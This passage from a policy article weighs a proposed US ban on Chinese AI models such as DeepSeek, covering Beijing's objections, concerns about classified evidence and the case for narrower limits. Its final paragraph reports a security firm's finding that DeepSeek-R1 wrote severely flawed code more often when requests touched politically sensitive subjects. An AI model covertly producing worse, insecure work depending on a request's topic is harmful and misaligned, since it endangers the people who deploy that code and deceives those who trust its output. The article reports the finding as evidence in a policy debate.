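An American ban would have little effect abroad, where anyone could still download the weights. It could also damage the talks that might one day lead to advance notice of releases. When China's commerce ministry condemned the DeepSeek order and the October sanctions, it urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing objects to most American restrictions, so its objections are not a strong reason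 to avoid a narrow ban.

The former State Department official favours a tough policy towards Chinese developers but thought a rush to ban their models would fail. Businesses and allied governments would see a ban without published evidence as arbitrary. Part of the House chairs' evidence is in a classified annex, which foreign governments and most companies cannot check.

The published evidence supports narrower limits. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. That is a good reason to keep R1 away from government software, but a much weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using a different company's model to summarise support calls.
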